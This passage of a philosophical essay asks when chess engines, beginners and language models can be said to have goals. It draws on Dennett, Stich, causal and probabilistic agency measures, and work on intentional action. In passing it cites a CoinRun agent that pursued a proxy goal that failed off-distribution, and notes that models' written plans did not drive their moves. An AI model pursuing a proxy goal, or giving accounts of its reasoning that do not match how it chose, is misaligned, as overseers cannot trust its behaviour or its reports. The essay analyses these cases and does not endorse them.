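The "soft line" is to describe a range of imperfect agents, with different limits on memory and reasoning, and find out which of them best predicts a particular person. Dennett doubted this approach, and compared fixing a permitted level of error to adding a rule to chess under which a game is legal if it contains no more than k illegal moves. He later accepted that people learn and use each other's weaknesses, but insisted that they start by assuming rationality and then correct for those weaknesses.

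The comparison with illegal moves seems unfair to the soft line. The model of four-in-a-row players assumes that they search a few moves ahead and overlook some features. It predicts how far they will fall short of good play without lowering the standard for it, and it would be a worse model if it left out their errors.

Stich prefers to drop ideal rationality. On his account, we say what someone believes by comparing her state of mind with one we could be in ourselves. Familiar mistakes cause no difficulty because we make them too. We struggle only when someone reasons in a way we can't imagine. Stich gives the example of Otto, whose job is to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. Otto says that he saw the light and remembered the instruction, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. Nobody will accept this, and people will look for a hidden motive.

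This account helps explain why weak chess programs seem so odd. When Stockfish is set to play badly, it may find several excellent moves and then play a terrible one, because a partly random number changed the scores of its candidate moves. Every chess player has overlooked a pawn and can imagine someone else doing so, but Stockfish didn't overlook anything, so we can't understand its bad move in that way. It may therefore be harder to say what a weak program believes than what an equally weak person believes, even though we can read the program's code.

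Stich's account works less well for goals. AlphaZero also chooses moves very differently than we do, but few people struggle to understand the claim that it is trying to win.

### Whether a goal requires any success

In *Goal-directedness*, Rogers starts from the idea that having a goal should be mostly independent of competence. If a beginner plays 100 games against her brother and 100 against Stockfish, she may win half of the first set and none of the second. She still wants to win when she changes opponents, so her results can't determine whether she has that goal.

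The opposing view is that a goal has to explain something about the player's behaviour, and that it can't if the player has no success at all. Dennett discusses a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we already knew that and chose the belief and desire to fit. Similarly, someone could claim that a program that picks legal moves at random desperately wants to win but is incompetent, and could just as well claim that it desperately wants to lose.

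*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter rule, the *unity condition*: we can speak of beliefs and desires only when they bring together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. This would exclude thermostats, which Dennett is willing to describe as having a few beliefs. A thermostat does one kind of thing, and we can describe that without attributing desires to it.

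The three kinds of player come out as follows:

- The random mover has no goal in the game on either view. Its moves would be the same whatever counted as winning, and no goal connects them.
- The beginner has a goal on both views, provided that the second view doesn't require her to win. She moves her king out of danger, takes a queen when she notices that it is undefended, and groans when her opponent does the same to her. Wanting to win connects all of these.
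- Stockfish easily meets both standards at full strength. At its weakest setting it still searches for good moves, and they affect what it plays even after the program has added noise.

So the two views are closer than they seem. A player can have a goal without getting good results, but her behaviour has to depend on the goal in some way. A person who has never played chess can meet this condition before her first game by asking for lessons. A program that only outputs moves has no other behaviour, so if its moves don't depend on a goal, any evidence of one would have to come from inside the program.

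### Agents and devices

Several researchers have tried to define goals precisely enough to calculate whether a system has one. Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's choice between stances into a problem in probability. They describe a *device* directly, by a rule that says what it does in response to each input. They describe an *agent* by a function that it optimises, and work out its behaviour from that. An observer then proceeds in three steps:

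1. He lists possible devices and possible agents, and gives each a probability before seeing any behaviour.
2. He calculates how likely the observed behaviour would be for each of them.
3. He uses Bayes' rule to find the total probability that the system is an agent rather than a device.

Suppose a beginner sees ten chess positions, each with 30 legal moves, one of which is checkmate, and she gives mate in six of them. An observer considers two hypotheses about her. The first is that she is a device that moves at random. The second is that she is an agent that wants to give mate, finds the move 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise picks one of the other 29 moves at random. Her choices are about a million times more likely under the second hypothesis. Even if the observer initially thought the first was a thousand times more probable, he should now favour the second by about a thousand to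 one.

The result depends on which agents the observer listed. If he had included only agents that never miss a checkmate, the player's first missed checkmate would have ruled them all out, and he would have had to call her a device. A weak player with a clear goal therefore counts as an agent only if the observer allows for agents with her kind of weakness.

The observer must also consider more sophisticated devices. A device with the rule "If there is a mate in one, play it 60 per cent of the time" predicts these ten choices exactly as well as the agent does. The rule does not apply to positions without a mate in one, where the observer would need more rules for captures, threats and exposed kings. The goal of winning can cover all of these. Whether it makes for a simpler description depends partly on how he measures simplicity and how much he has to add about the beginner's mistakes.

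### Adapting to different consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

To apply this to chess, a researcher would draw a causal diagram of a game, with arrows from each move to its consequences and the final result. He would add a second set of variables for the rules that govern the first set, such as the player's policy and the rule for winning. He could then change the rule for winning and see whether the policy changes in response.

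If we told a beginner that the player who gets checkmated now wins, she would start to expose her king. She would probably do it clumsily, and a strong player might still beat her under the new rule by refusing to checkmate her. But unlike the random mover, she would have changed her policy because the consequences changed, and the definition requires only that.

The method can also help separate final from instrumental goals. Kenton and colleagues ask whether a system still responds to changes in something once it no longer affects anything else. Clara took the black queen because she thought it would help her win. If the rules changed so that capturing the queen made no difference to the rest of the game, she would lose interest in it once she understood the new rules. Hugo, who wants only to capture the queen, would still go after it.

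Of the three measures, this one comes closest to treating goals as independent of competence. Its main difficulty is deciding when to make the change. If we changed the rules and trained AlphaZero again from scratch, it would learn to play differently. If we changed them after training and told it nothing, it would continue to play for checkmate. A beginner only needs someone to explain the new rules, so if the change must come after training, a beginner could pass where one of the strongest players in the world fails. One could reasonably reply that the system that adapts in AlphaZero's case includes the training process, and perhaps its programmers.

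### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a number instead of a yes or no. Their measure is the improvement in prediction that an observer gets by assuming that a system pursues a certain goal. It uses the exponential rule from earlier, with its choice sharpness β. For a single choice among n moves, the calculation is:

score = highest value, over all β, of [average log₂ P(move) + log₂ n]

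Here P(move) is the probability that the exponential rule gives the move, and the average is over the moves the player makes. The observer chooses a goal, such as winning, and uses it to give each move a value. He then finds the β that best predicts the player's choices. Adding log₂ n compares this prediction with one that treats all moves as equally likely, so a player whose moves have nothing to do with the goal scores zero.

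The table applies this to the position used earlier, where three moves have winning chances of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30.

| Player | How often she picks each move (%) | Score for the goal of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 33, 33, 33 | 0 |
| Weaker | 55, 33, 12 | 0.21 |
| Strong | 71, 26, 4 | 0.56 |
| Perfect | 100, 0, 0 | 1.58 |

The score rises with skill, so it doesn't distinguish having a goal from being good at achieving it. It also depends only on moves, so the noisy, half-hearted and mistaken players from earlier all score 0.21, even the one who was trying to lose. This is reasonable for a measure of how far a player's behaviour is directed at winning, but the score doesn't measure how much she wants to win.

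Clara is a harder case. In the position with the black queen she always plays a losing move, so assuming that she is trying to win doesn't help predict her move. (If β can be negative, assuming that she avoids winning predicts it best.) If the observer instead scores each move by Clara's own count of the pieces after Black's reply, he can predict her choice perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues allow an observer to try a set of possible goals, and one who did this for Clara would find that she is strongly directed at winning material.

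This is right about what she aims for on each move, but it treats her means of winning as her goal. To avoid this mistake, the observer would have to include her false beliefs in his model of the game. He could then find that she is strongly directed at winning after all, but he would need some other way to know what she believes.

### Whether a lucky checkmate is intentional

A player can have a goal and achieve it without having done so intentionally. In 1997, the psychologist Bertram Malle and the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people call an action intentional only if the person wants an outcome, believes the action will lead to it, intends to perform the action, is aware of performing it, and has the skill to perform it.

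Bridewell, in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or “Intending” to Improve Cognitive Systems*, illustrates the last condition with someone playing darts for the first time. He aims all three darts at the bullseye, but only the first hits it. He wanted and tried to hit the bullseye, and his intention helped cause the hit, but many people would call it beginner's luck. To illustrate awareness, Bridewell describes Amelia, who decides to give away her old coat but can't find it. Her mother has already put it in a box that Amelia then takes to the donation centre. Amelia has given away her coat, as she intended, but without knowing it.

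Suppose a beginner has a white rook on e4, and the black king is trapped on g8 behind its own pawns. She moves the rook to e8 because she likes giving check, and she realises that the game is over only when her opponent shakes her hand. Much like Amelia, she wanted to win and did, but she wasn't aware of it when she moved. This fits well with Anscombe's idea that an action is intentional *under a description*. The beginner intentionally gave check, but she didn't intentionally give checkmate, even though both were the same move.

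Suppose instead that she knows one of two checks is mate but can't work out which, and guesses correctly. This is closer to the darts case. She intentionally tried to give mate, but she succeeded by luck.

The case is harder if she usually misses mates like this one but happens to see it today. She isn't reliable at giving checkmate in general, but once she has seen that the move is mate, she can play it as reliably as a grandmaster, because she only has to put the rook on e8. Luck affected whether the darts player's throw did what he intended, while in her case it affected only whether she thought of the move. It seems right to say that she gave mate intentionally, and that the skill Malle and Knobe's participants had in mind was the skill to carry out an intention, not the skill to think of it.

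A strong chess program easily meets the skill condition. It may also meet a modest version of the awareness condition. Bridewell suggests that we might require only that an agent can report which intentions it is carrying out, and Stockfish can display "mate in three", with the moves, before it plays the first of them. This doesn't show that Stockfish is conscious. The argument also doesn't apply to Leela's network playing without search, because the network outputs only probabilities and predictions.

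Intentions also involve commitment. Bridewell draws on Michael Bratman's view that an intention stores the result of earlier deliberation, so that a person doesn't have to decide everything again and can make other plans around it. Stockfish searches again on every move. It may reuse some of its earlier calculations, but it switches to a different line if another move now gets a higher score. In this respect, a beginner who decides on move ten to attack the king, and is still attacking it on move twenty when she should be defending, has more of an intention than the engine does.

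### What makes it true that a machine has a goal

Philosophers who agree about how a program works can still disagree about whether it has goals. *Interpretationists*, including Dennett, think a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict its behaviour. *Representationalists* think it must also have internal states that represent the world or its aims and cause its behaviour. Sceptics think talk of what a machine wants is at best a useful metaphor.

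AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a good example for interpretationists. Bridewell says that when the Go champion Lee Sedol played against it, he couldn't predict its moves from its code and had to think about what a rational opponent would do. Critics may say that this only shows the limits of human knowledge, since a sufficiently clever physicist could predict every move without mentioning goals. Dennett replies that such a physicist would miss something real. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders some shares, but don't realise that he could have placed the same order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. Likewise, many different networks would have found the same winning move as AlphaGo, and the easiest way to describe what they have in common is to say what they were trying to do.

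One weakness of this view is that a goal may predict a system's behaviour so far but not in new situations, as the AI researcher Rohin Shah points out in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021). For example, "it wants the coin" predicted the behaviour of the CoinRun agent described earlier on every training level, but failed when the coin moved. jbkjr replies that we can require the attributed goal to predict behaviour in new situations too, but accepts that this requires further assumptions about how the system works inside. This is a large concession, because interpretationists were supposed to be able to attribute goals without considering a system's internal workings.

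Another commenter on the same post mentions a metal ball that seems to move with a purpose because a hidden magnet controls it. We would take back the claim that the ball has a goal as soon as we found the magnet, even if it had let us predict the ball's movements perfectly. Stich makes a similar argument about people, using Dennett's admission that it would be unsettling to discover that some "people" are puppets that Martians control remotely. Stich asks why this should matter if belief is only a matter of prediction, since the puppets would be just as predictable as before.

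Representationalists can explain both cases, because the states that cause the behaviour aren't in the ball or the puppets. They can also cite experiments on networks. When Karvonen removed a piece from a language model's internal representation of the board, the model mostly stopped outputting moves for that piece. This is good evidence that the representation guides its moves, as a belief would. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that researchers should try to interpret AI systems in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire, and challenges them to build a "thought logger" that would record a system's attitudes over time.

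A logger would have to do more than find stored information. Dennett gives the example of a man who owns an English encyclopaedia but can't read English. He possesses the information in one sense, but not in the sense that explains what he does. Maia-2 encodes many threats that it doesn't respond to when it imitates weak players. A logger that listed them all as beliefs would make the network look much better informed than its play suggests.

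Goals are harder for representationalists to account for than beliefs. In *A Cure for the Common Code?* (1978), Dennett reports a programmer's complaint that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because opponents could count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program represented that principle, and the behavior resulted from many other parts working together. A strict representationalist has to call the remark false, despite its usefulness. A more relaxed one can accept it as a description of a tendency and reserve the word "goal" for something that ranks outcomes and guides the choice between them.

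By that standard, AlphaZero has the goal of winning when it uses its search, and interpretationists would agree. The two sides may disagree about Leela's network without search. It plays well enough that assuming it is trying to win predicts much of its play, but a representationalist would want evidence of such a part inside it before saying it has that goal.

With a language model, we must also ask whether the goal belongs to the model or to the character it plays. Shanahan and colleagues distinguish the two, so a sceptic can say that the character wants to win a game of four-in-a-row and the model only continues a text. This argument is strong if the model has only learned to imitate human writing. It is weaker if developers have trained the model further on the results of games or other tasks, because that training rewards success whether or not the text resembles anything a person would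 write.

Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply both interpretationist and representationalist standards to language models. They argue that the models have internal representations, but that the evidence on whether they have stable dispositions to act is inconclusive, though some of the better evidence comes from games. A researcher can test for stability in a game by rewording the instructions without changing their meaning. If a model plays to win under one wording and for something else under another, no single goal predicts its behaviour well. If a model plays badly but keeps trying to make four in a row under every wording, there is more reason to say it has a goal than there is for a stronger model whose aim changes with the wording.

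A model's written account of its plans does not meet either standard by itself. In the four-in-a-row tournament, the long variations that models wrote out had little effect on their choices and did not help to predict them, so both sides should deny that a model made its move because it foresaw the fifth move of a variation.

Sceptics also argue that, for every system of this kind, words like "want" and "intend" lead people to expect much more than a game-playing program can deliver. We expect someone who intends to win to practise, to ask for advice, and to change her plans for the evening if the game runs late. Bridewell, who isn't a sceptic about machine intentions in principle, complains that people apply such words loosely to AlphaGo, and that this hides how little the words explain. A sceptic might add that nothing is at stake for a program, because it doesn't mind losing.

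Dennett can answer that the sceptic may use whatever words she likes, since "the program selects moves that raise its predicted score" leads to the same predictions as "it wants to win". That is true within a single game, so part of the dispute is verbal. But the sceptic is right that "wants" ordinarily suggests more, and a careful writer can say which of those expectations a particular program meets. Whether a program minds losing is a separate question, because minding seems to require feelings. Someone who thinks no chess program has feelings can still ask whether the program was trying to win when it lost its queen.
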